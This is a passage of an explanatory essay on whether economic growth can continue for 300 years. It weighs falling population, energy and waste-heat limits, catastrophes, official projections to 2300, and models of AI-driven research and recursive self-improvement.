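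Another reader thought Hanson had the causes backwards, since innovation allowed population to grow, and suggested that a world with a tenth as many people but much better institutions could invent more than ours. In 1900, a world of about 1.6 billion people was developing electric power, cars and modern chemistry, but a small number of researchers could make those discoveries with simple equipment. A future world that shrank back to 1.6 billion would have better schools and tools, but the easy discoveries of 1900 would already have been made.

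The length of the pause is the least certain part of the claim. Suppose output halves three times, which takes 180 years at Hanson's middle rate, and then grows by 1% a year as population recovers. Output would take another 210 years to regain its old peak, so the pause would last almost four centuries. If fertility recovered after only one halving, the pause would last 130 years.

### What could replace population growth

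The most promising reply is that the world wastes most of its talent. By UNESCO's count, there are about 1,400 researchers per million people worldwide, compared with about 8,000 in South Korea. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found in 2020 that contestants from poor countries in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Rich countries waste talent too. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

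If the whole world reached South Korea's ratio, there would be about six times as many researchers. In the worked example with β = 3, steady growth of 1% needs 3% more researchers a year, so a sixfold rise would sustain that growth for about 60 years. A rise to one person in 20, a far higher share than in any country today, would sustain it for about 120 years. If population fell by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by 4% a year, and the two periods would shrink to 45 and 90 years. Even 120 years, though long for economic policy, is less than half of a three-century forecast.

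The world could also raise the number of researchers quickly and then hold it steady. A sixfold increase today would speed up growth at first, and after 300 years technology would be at 3.8 times today's level instead of 2.15. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year after the increase, technology would level off at 2.7 times today's level, compared with 1.59 without the increase.

Both calculations assume that new researchers are as good as existing ones. According to the column republished by SIEPR, each additional researcher is likely to be less productive as the share rises. This applies mainly to rich countries, where people with a gift for research already have a good chance of becoming researchers. In countries where few people get that chance, the next researcher could easily be better than the current average. Jones estimated in 2002 that more schooling and a larger share of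 researchers accounted for about 80% of growth in American income per worker between 1950 and 1993. This would explain why income growth hardly responded as population growth slowed, but it also means that much of recent growth came from increases that must eventually end.

Fertility could also recover through selection. If some families have many children, and those children do the same, their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that because fertility is partly heritable, world population is unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future. Suppose 99% of a world of 10 billion has 1.6 children per woman and the other 1% has four. The total falls for four generations, to about 4.7 billion. By the fifth generation the two groups are equally large, and after seven generations (about 210 years) the total is back above 10 billion.

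This result depends on children staying in the group. A group whose women have four children each has 1.9 times as many children as it needs to replace itself, so it stops growing if about 48% of them adopt the habits of the majority. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, made this objection in a 2022 study. Parents' and children's family sizes are only weakly related, and fertility has fallen within many high-fertility groups. A biologically inherited tendency to have more children may be harder to leave behind than a religious upbringing, but it would raise fertility more slowly.

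A recovery in population would not automatically bring back research. The Amish in North America are one of the best candidates for the growing 1%, because they double their numbers about every 20 years and keep most of their children in the community, but they leave school at about 14.

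## Physical limits and catastrophes over the next few centuries

Even a world with plenty of researchers could not grow at today's rates forever, because matter and energy are finite. Some physical limits are thousands of years away, but others could stop present trends within a few centuries. A war or a pandemic could interrupt those trends at any time.

### More than one world economy per atom

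Karnofsky adapts a calculation from Overcoming Bias to support his claim that growth can't go on. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even if all its mass is hydrogen, the lightest element. People could not reach another galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

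After 300 years at the same rate, the economy would be only about 380 times larger. The calculation is good evidence that growth must end eventually, but not that it will end soon. Even if people never left the Earth, which has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, the economy would take about 5,800 years to grow to the size of one present-day economy per atom.

Some readers objected that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song or medicine may need no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by imagining that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth 300 million times today's annual output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach their total value in about 9,150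 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become some 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky grants that this doesn't prove 2% growth impossible. He also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of everything people value. Official statistics only compare each year with the one before, at the prices of the time, so nobody has to judge whether life in the year 10,000 is 10⁷⁰ times as valuable as life today. Measured growth could therefore continue longer than his argument suggests, though the difference hardly matters to a forecast for 2300.

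### Energy and waste heat

Growth in energy use would reach its limits much sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) started from current energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) and assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which is close to the average of the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth after just over 400 years, the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years, and the output of all the stars in the Milky Way after 2,400 years.

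Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it radiates as much as it receives. Murphy's formula for the surface temperature is

T = [(F(1 − a) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

where T is in kelvins, F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), a is the share reflected (0.293), and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 33 degrees are the warming from greenhouse gases. The term p is human energy use divided by the area of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun. It is now about 0.14 watts per square metre, compared with about 960 from absorbed sunlight. The table applies the formula to growth of 2.3% a year from today:

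| Years from now | Energy use in terawatts | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9 °C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9 °C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65 °C |

Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water soon after the time shown in the last row. Murphy uses this to show that extending the trend is absurd. He expects growth in energy use to end within decades, because fossil fuels made most of that growth possible and it has been slowing for 50 years.

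Waste heat would threaten life long before it boiled the oceans. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites simulations in which rapid warming of about 6 °C causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Warming of 12 °C could make large regions too hot for people, and at about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its water. Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by around 1% a year.

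Those 1,000 years are counted from the start of exponential growth, which on Earth was around 1800, and energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since then. Starting from today's level, Murphy's formula gives 6 °C of warming after about 650 years of 1% annual growth, 330 years of 2% growth or 280 years of 2.3% growth. Energy use would therefore reach the waste-heat limit within three centuries only if it keeps growing by more than 2% a year.

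Clean energy doesn't remove the limit, since a fusion reactor releases heat too. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy to a tenth would delay the limit by only a century at Murphy's growth rate. Solar panels add less heat because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that panels add at most about 30% as much heat as other sources, but panels can't collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth. The lasting solutions are to let energy use level off or to move much of it into space.

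### Growth without more energy

If energy use levels off, technology can still improve. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, separate the causes of growth in energy use:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07%. If population and energy use stayed constant while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could grow by 1.2% a year, or 36-fold over 300 years. If population stopped growing but income per person and efficiency kept rising at their past rates, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year and reach the heat limit in about 1,500 to 2,000 years. The UN's population projections make both cases more plausible than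 three more centuries of Murphy's 2.3% annual growth in energy use.

A 36-fold rise in output per unit of energy is a demanding assumption. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Most of the gain would have to come from people spending more on things that need little energy.

Murphy thinks that shift has limits too. If half of all spending went on physical resources, their supply stopped growing, and the economy kept growing tenfold each century, physical resources would account for 5% of spending after one century and 0.5% after two. Murphy finds it ludicrous that food and energy could become almost free, since one person could buy them all and raise the price. He expects the share spent on physical resources to stop falling, and economic growth to stop when it does, probably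 well within a century.

The second step doesn't follow. If people always spend a quarter of their income on a fixed supply of physical goods, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year, statisticians will record overall growth of about 1.5%. The physical goods will become more expensive. Abbot and Malani add that output is not a physical quantity. A pill that prevents dementia may take no more energy to make than a useless one, but people would pay far more for it. We can't tell from the heat calculation whether such improvements can continue for centuries, because they depend on ideas. Murphy himself writes that an end to economic growth need not mean an end to innovation.

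Abbot and Malani also built a model in which research gets harder, using the β from Charles Jones's theory. The world reaches the heat limit in under 100 years if β is 2.5, in about 300 years if it is 1.045, and never if it is 0.9. The dates vary so much because the model assumes that output keeps growing at its historical rate, with extra energy making up for any shortfall in technology. Energy accounts for only about 2% of income in the model, so offsetting a 1% shortfall in technology takes about 65% more energy. In a real economy, growth would almost certainly slow instead, so the earliest dates are not credible forecasts. The wide range of results is also a reason to put little confidence in any single date.

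### Naudé's estimates

The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a preliminary discussion paper (IZA no. 18447), argues that the Industrial Revolution began humanity's final phase. He gives industrial civilisation about 400 years on thermodynamic grounds, and 900 to 13,000 years on biological and Bayesian ones. The figures measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Main assumptions |
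|---|---|---|
| About 400 years | Latest date for growth in energy use to stop | Energy use on Earth grows by 2.3% a year |
| 900 years | Even chance that the human species has ended | We are random members of the human race, and births stay at 134 million a year |
| 13,000 years | Upper end of a 95% range for industrial civilisation | We live at a random moment in a period that began in 1700 |

The first estimate is Murphy's calculation that the oceans would boil after 414 years of growth in energy use. This limits how long the growth can last but doesn't predict a collapse, since people could carry on without increasing their energy use. Naudé's conclusion gives 400 years for growth of 1.8%, but Murphy's calculation gives about 525 at that rate. Naudé also says the oceans would boil in about 26 years if machines far more capable than people raised economic growth to 35% a year, though his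 own equation gives 30.

Naudé gets the 900 years by taking the 117 billion people born so far, assuming an even chance that at least as many are still to come, and dividing by annual births. The result depends heavily on future birth rates. He finds that the same reasoning gives about 3,500 years if population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there.

Applying Gott's rule to the 326 years since 1700 gives a range of eight to 13,000 more years, with a midpoint of 326. Counting births gives a midpoint of 900 more years and an upper extreme of about 34,000. The 900 and the 13,000 don't belong in one range, because the first is a midpoint and the second is an upper extreme. Both methods share the weaknesses that Caves found in Gott's rule.

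The biological argument uses the "hard steps" model of the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. If something that requires several very unlikely steps happens within a limited period, it usually happens near the end. Naudé counts six such steps before the Industrial Revolution and infers that humanity's time is nearly over. But the model needs an independent closing date, such as the one the brightening Sun sets for life on Earth, and human societies have no comparable date. The count of six is also doubtful. When Naudé estimated the number from existing figures for world output, he got 0.6. He then calculated what past output would have been if the number were six.

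### What past catastrophes did to technology

Growth could also cause a collapse before it reaches any absolute limit. Donella Meadows and colleagues modeled this possibility in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In most runs of their computer model, industry and population overshot what the planet could support and collapsed before 2100. Murphy says the world has not yet departed significantly from those runs. This is weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because scenarios with and without one can look much alike until output peaks. Abbot and Malani repeat the common criticism that the report neglected improvements in productivity.

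Europe as a whole kept its main technologies through the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of its people in about five years. By the 1450s, Johannes Gutenberg was printing books and Portuguese sailors were exploring the African coast in improved ships.

The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. Governments also funded rapid wartime progress in radar, jet engines, antibiotics, nuclear reactors and electronic computers. Some of this work would have happened in peacetime, and the war prevented other research, so its net effect on technology is hard to judge. Japan and West Germany had regained their pre-war incomes per person by about 1956. They could buy machines and borrow techniques from the United States, whose factories were undamaged. A large nuclear war might leave no undamaged industrial country to help the others rebuild.

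Research on how long states last is less reassuring. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states with the statistical methods that doctors use to study deaths. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Under Gott's rule, by contrast, a longer past always implies a longer future.

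Technology can survive the end of a state, as when a new dynasty rules the same farmers and smiths. The lifespans of states are therefore weak evidence about how long technological progress lasts, though they are useful evidence about how long political order lasts. Luke Kemp, who worked on that study, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that inequality and exploitation by rulers made states fragile, and that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because states have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves without modern supply chains.

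### A setback or a lasting end

For a forecast of three centuries, how long a catastrophe interrupts progress matters more than how much damage it does at its worst. If progress that raises income by 2% a year stops for 50 years and then resumes, income after 300 years is about 140 times today's level instead of 380. If it stops for 200 years, income is about seven times today's level.

Nobody has seen a worldwide loss of technology, so whether people could recover from one is partly guesswork. Survivors would have books, refined metal in the ruins and the knowledge that machines such as engines are possible. But only specialists have many of the necessary skills, and by Henrich's reasoning a small, isolated group could lose the hardest ones. Earlier generations would also have used up much of the most accessible coal and oil. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks civilisation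 would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though he worries about the depleted coal. History gives more reason to expect a return to farming than to industry, because farming began independently in several regions and industrialisation only once.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. His estimate covers extinction and a collapse from which people never recover, and he attributes most of the risk to technology. The figure is his personal judgement, since there are no past cases to count.

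Naudé argues that if nuclear war has any constant chance of happening each year, humanity's chance of surviving approaches zero over time. If that yearly chance is p, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for T years is (1 − p)^T, which approaches zero at a rate that depends on p. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years is 74%; at 1%, it is only 5%. Humanity's chance of surviving could be higher than these figures, because people might survive a nuclear war and rebuild.

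## Forecasts for the coming centuries, with and without machine researchers

Institutions that set climate policy are among the few that need forecasts to 2300, because much of the carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air centuries from now. Their projections show what careful forecasters assume about growth when they have to give a number.

### Official projections to 2300

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Prest and colleagues explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021) that the estimate has to include damage two or three hundred years ahead, so it needs a forecast of economic growth over the same period.

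Growth affects the estimate in two opposite ways. A richer world has more to lose from warming, but it can also better afford the loss, so economists discount the damage more heavily. In the usual formula, the discount rate is

r = ρ + ηg

where g is growth in income per person, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that ρ is 0.5%, η is 1.5, and some damage 200 years from now will cost $100 if income grows by 1% a year. Discounted at 2%, that damage counts as $1.90 today. If income grows by 2% a year instead, damage in proportion to income will be $717, but the discount rate is 3.5%, so it counts as only 74 cents. In this example, slower growth more than doubles the value of preventing the damage. Rennert and colleagues likewise find that slow-growth futures contribute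 a lot to the social cost of carbon.

American agencies used the number for more than a decade to set fuel economy standards for vehicles and emissions rules for power plants. New York State used it to set payments to nuclear plants. The number's influence has depended on who is president. *How Do We Price an Unknowable Risk?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the first Trump administration counted only the harm to Americans. In 2021, President Biden reconvened the group of agencies responsible for the number, and President Trump disbanded the group in January 2025.

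For its early estimates, on which the US government based regulations, that group extended five scenarios from 2100 to 2300 by assuming that the growth rates of population and output would fall in a straight line to zero. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine noted in 2017 that the group had given no reason for this assumption. If income per person is growing by 1.5% a year in 2100, it rises only 4.4-fold by 2300 under this assumption, compared with 20-fold if the growth rate stays constant.

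Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, led an effort to replace those scenarios with probabilities. It started from a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, who used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years and then split each country's income into two parts:

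y = f + c

Here y is the logarithm of income per person, f is a trend shared by all countries, and c is the country's position relative to that trend. The growth rate of f can drift, so one slow half-century can follow another. Even with all this data, Müller and colleagues found that income a century ahead is very uncertain. Their model also extrapolates from the past century, and none of its data predate modern economic growth.

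RFF then interviewed ten experts on economic growth for about two hours each. The interviewers asked eleven questions with known answers to test how well each expert judged uncertainty, and gave more weight to those who did well. The experts then estimated income per person in the rich countries of the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Most expected growth to be slower than over the past hundred years. The reason they named most often for very slow growth was climate change, followed by war, natural catastrophes and health crises. The most common reason for very fast growth was rapid technological progress.

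To combine the two sources, RFF kept the 2,000 possible futures from the statistical model but changed the probability of each until their spread matched a target. The target was based only on the model up to 2030 and only on the experts from 2200. The experts' combined forecast had a lower median and a narrower range than the model's, with a 98% chance that long-run growth would be between −0.6% and 4.4% a year. From 2020 to 2300, growth of −0.6% a year would leave incomes at less than a fifth of their starting level, while 4.4% would multiply them by about 170,000. RFF's median path for the world is only slightly above the slowest-growing of the standard scenarios that climate researchers use.

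This wide range still leaves out a singularity and most kinds of collapse. RFF removed futures in the extreme tails, such as those with average growth below −1% or above 5% a year through 2300, because no country had experienced such growth for so long. By the same rule, a forecaster in 1700 would have ruled out the growth of the last two centuries. RFF also excluded one of the ten experts for considering events that end civilisation, which were outside the survey's scope. These choices may be suitable for setting a carbon price, but they mean the projections are not evidence that a collapse or singularity is unlikely. Long stagnation remains possible, though the experts thought average growth even slightly below zero was highly unlikely.

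RFF's population forecast has a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and a 90% range of 2.8 to 20.5 billion. RFF combined this forecast with its income forecast by drawing from the two independently. A world of 3 billion people therefore has the same chance of fast income growth as a world of 20 billion. If growth depends on the number of researchers, this method overstates growth in the futures where population shrinks most. The experts may have allowed for a smaller population in general, but they couldn't have tied their growth estimates to each population path.

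The economist William Nordhaus made a simpler choice in DICE, one of three models behind the government's early estimates. He fixed the path of productivity in advance. In the 2016 version, TFP grows by about 1.6% a year in 2015, and this growth rate then falls by about half a percent of itself each year. The table compares the result with the exponential and additive rules, starting from the same growth rate and with TFP in 2015 set at 1:

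| Year | Annual TFP growth in DICE | TFP in DICE | Constant percentage growth | Constant yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.0% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 2200 | 0.6% | 6.7 | 19 | 3.9 |
| 2300 | 0.4% | 11 | 90 | 5.5 |

Nordhaus's path never rises above about 23 times the 2015 level, so modern growth slows even in this standard model. But the slowdown is an assumption, unconnected in the model to births or the difficulty of research, and it would be the same if the population halved.

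### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge imagined how the same centuries might pass without a singularity. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, computers keep getting more powerful, but nobody learns to write software that makes full use of them. Large automation projects fail, companies lose interest in faster chips, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. By 2040, the singularity's enthusiasts are elderly and it still hasn't happened.

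He then described three ways the long future could go:

- In "A Return to MADness", countries under environmental stress return to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. One day deterrence fails.
- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully to around 3 billion and everyone reaches a high standard of living. People have thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries they missed while technology was moving too fast.
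- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and people rebuild it. Archaeologists become heroes, along with "software dumpster divers" who recover lost programs.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted his talk, reported that he thought the Wheel of Time the most probable of the three scenarios. He reasoned that the Earth is unstable and technology is destructive, so even good planning will fail eventually. He did not estimate how often it would fail, and said that "we know almost nothing about such cycles".

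People living through the growth phase of such a cycle would find it hard to recognise. Suppose incomes grow by 1.5% a year for 200 years, which multiplies them by about 20, and a disaster then cuts them by 95%. Average growth over the whole cycle is about zero, but some eight generations in a row would have seen only growth. No past cycle was worldwide, since the declines before 1500 were regional, but nuclear weapons make a worldwide collapse easier to imagine now than it was in Roman times.

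The Age of Failed Dreams looks less likely now than it did in 2007. One of Vinge's signs of it was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic is describing its own product. But the failure Vinge imagined, in which hardware improves but there is no capable software to run on it, has not happened.

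### Machines in place of births

Machines matter to a 300-year forecast because they could allow the number of researchers to grow without population growth. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, and fertility is falling almost everywhere. If a computer program can do a scientist's work, the number of researchers will depend on how many computers people can build and power.

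In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether world output could start growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, his definition of explosive growth. Like Kremer, he attributed the long acceleration of growth to a feedback loop between population and ideas. From about 1880, people in the leading economies responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. That broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. Growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising exponentially.

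Davidson drew two forecasts from this explanation. If people remain the only researchers, growth will slow as population growth ends. If machines can replace them, more output will pay for more machines, more machines will produce more ideas, and growth will accelerate again. He concluded that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible. He found the theories that predict constant growth unconvincing, because most of them need some number in the model to have exactly the right value.

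Charles Jones's equation shows why. Let H be the number of human researchers, and suppose that better technology lets each of them do the work of A^k unaided people. Then

growth rate of A = θH × A^(k − β)

Suppose β is 3, so that each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times harder. If machines also make each researcher eight times as effective with every doubling, k is 3 and a constant number of people can keep growth steady. Growth slows if k is lower and accelerates without limit if it is higher. With a constant population, growth is steady only if k equals β, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

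One reply is that market forces may bring the numbers into balance. Davidson discussed a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms appear at just the rate needed to keep growth constant. But that model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas in many real markets a few large firms have become more dominant.

Economists mostly expect something less dramatic. Respondents to a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus forecast average growth in world income per person of 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson argued that this isn't strong evidence against an explosion, because the economists were given growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, weren't asked about advanced AI, and rated their own expertise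 at six out of ten. His explanation has a weakness too, since it relies on the ancient output figures that Garfinkel criticised. But the forecast of a slowdown doesn't depend on those figures, and the forecast of an explosion depends mainly on whether machines can replace people.

### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching singularity should show early signs in economic statistics, and Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Computing becomes cheaper every year, but its effect on growth depends on how easily people can use it in place of other things. If they can do so easily, they will spend a growing share of their money on computing as its price falls. The fastest-improving part of the economy will then become most of the economy, and overall growth will rise. If computing is a poor substitute for things like food, housing and nursing, it will take up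 a shrinking share of spending as it gets cheaper, and slower-improving industries will determine the growth rate.

Nordhaus therefore checked whether spending was moving towards goods whose prices were falling fast, whether growth in productivity and wages was speeding up, and whether businesses were accumulating capital faster. Most of the results were evidence against an approaching singularity. Two trends were in the direction expected before a singularity. Owners of capital were receiving a growing share of income, and computers and software made up a growing share of capital, but both shares were rising so slowly that, if the trends continued, a singularity was roughly a century or more away.

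Nearly all his data came from before the current generation of AI, so we can't learn much from his results about its effects. His tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them as new statistics appear. But they may give little warning, because if machines first speed up research inside a few AI companies, national statistics will hardly change until those companies' products have spread through the economy.

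### How a few hard tasks can hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied the same obstacle by dividing production into tasks. Growing wheat requires ploughing, planting, harvesting and transport, and a perfect harvester is of little use on a field that nobody has planted. They call such tasks "weak links", because the scarcest one limits the whole. In their model, total output is

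Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the output of each task and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1, so no quantity of some tasks can fully replace the rest.

With σ at 0.5, the arithmetic is simple. If machines can do some tasks in unlimited amounts and the output of all the others stays the same, total output is multiplied by 1 divided by the remaining tasks' share of costs:

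| Share of costs in tasks that machines do without limit | Total output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit |

The gain would be larger if workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but output would still be finite until machines could do everything. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. It also warns that weak links may bring danger sooner, since someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

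Jones and Tonetti also used the model to explain past growth. They found that in automated tasks, machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. A better threshing machine soon stops raising output if people still have to do everything else by hand, so growth comes mainly from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They label the paper preliminary and say the numbers may change.

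They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy progress the way the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, later than Roodman's date of 2047. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

Other researchers doubt that weak links will cause so much delay. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he expects automation to come sooner. Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), model machines that learn from data. Data makes machines better at tasks they already do, lets them take on new ones, and doesn't wear out. In their model, these three properties lead to a growth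 explosion even if tasks are strong complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

In all of these models, unautomated tasks limit growth, which is consistent with the weak-link argument. The models differ on how long such tasks will remain. That difference is crucial for a forecast of the next 20 years, but over 300 years, a delay of several decades matters much less than whether some tasks will always need people.

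### How strong the feedback is now

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more human researchers or more computers. Two of the nine authors work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

The loop has three steps. A more capable model makes AI researchers more productive. They find better algorithms, so training a model of a given ability takes less computing. The saved computing then goes into making the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the strengths of its steps, and progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. This is the same comparison as between k and β, applied only to AI research.

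They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Historical data suggest that 1% better algorithms raise a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also estimated that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 0.065-point gain makes research about 1% more productive, or about 15% for each full point.

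The actual productivity gain seems to have been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster overall. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would require more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

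This result is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think each point has become more valuable. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. If staff became only twice as productive over those eight points, each added 9%.

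The threshold itself also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but they cite estimates from other studies that imply quite different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers called the estimates "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

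Acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running their models, and new algorithms may work well only in larger models that take more computing to train. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. Politics can also be an obstacle. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

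Even a lasting acceleration in AI might not spread to the whole economy. Machines improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

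Forecasters have been cautious as well. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone who has done very well in forecasting contests, gave 8%. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows the technology more closely and also has a stake in its success. The survey is more than a year old in a field that changes quickly, and neither forecast covers the coming centuries.

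### If there is no singularity

If there is no singularity, one likely reason is that machines able to do research never arrived. Growth would then probably slow, because such machines are the best substitute for a growing population. Yet people who find a singularity too speculative often assume steady progress instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. It ignores collapse, and each outcome's figure is its share of all the possibilities:

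| Research that machines can do | Probability | Singularity | Slowdown | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 40% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| Some | 30% | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Little | 30% | 0% | 24% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 30% | 38% | 32% |

Ruling out a singularity, which has a 30% chance, means dividing the probabilities of the other outcomes by the remaining 70%. This gives 54% for a slowdown and 46% for steady progress. Adding the full 30% to steady progress would wrongly put it at 62%. Ruling out a singularity also raises the chance that machines can do little research from 30% to 43%.

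The conditional argument doesn't make slowdown more likely relative to steady progress, because ruling out a singularity raises the chances of both by the same proportion. To change their relative chances, a forecaster needs to know why the singularity failed to happen. If software never became good enough, as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, only the row for "little" applies, and the chance of a slowdown in this example is 80%. If machines do a good deal of research but weak links or regulation hold growth back, the chance is 40%.

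That second case is the most serious challenge to the argument, because ordinary growth could continue with neither an explosion nor more births. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that an economy can grow at a constant rate while automation is far from complete. As machines take over more tasks, owners of capital receive a larger share of income. As the machines improve, the tasks they do become cheaper, which reduces that share and can balance the first effect. Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is consistent with this, because growth since 1950 came largely from partial automation and remained fairly steady.

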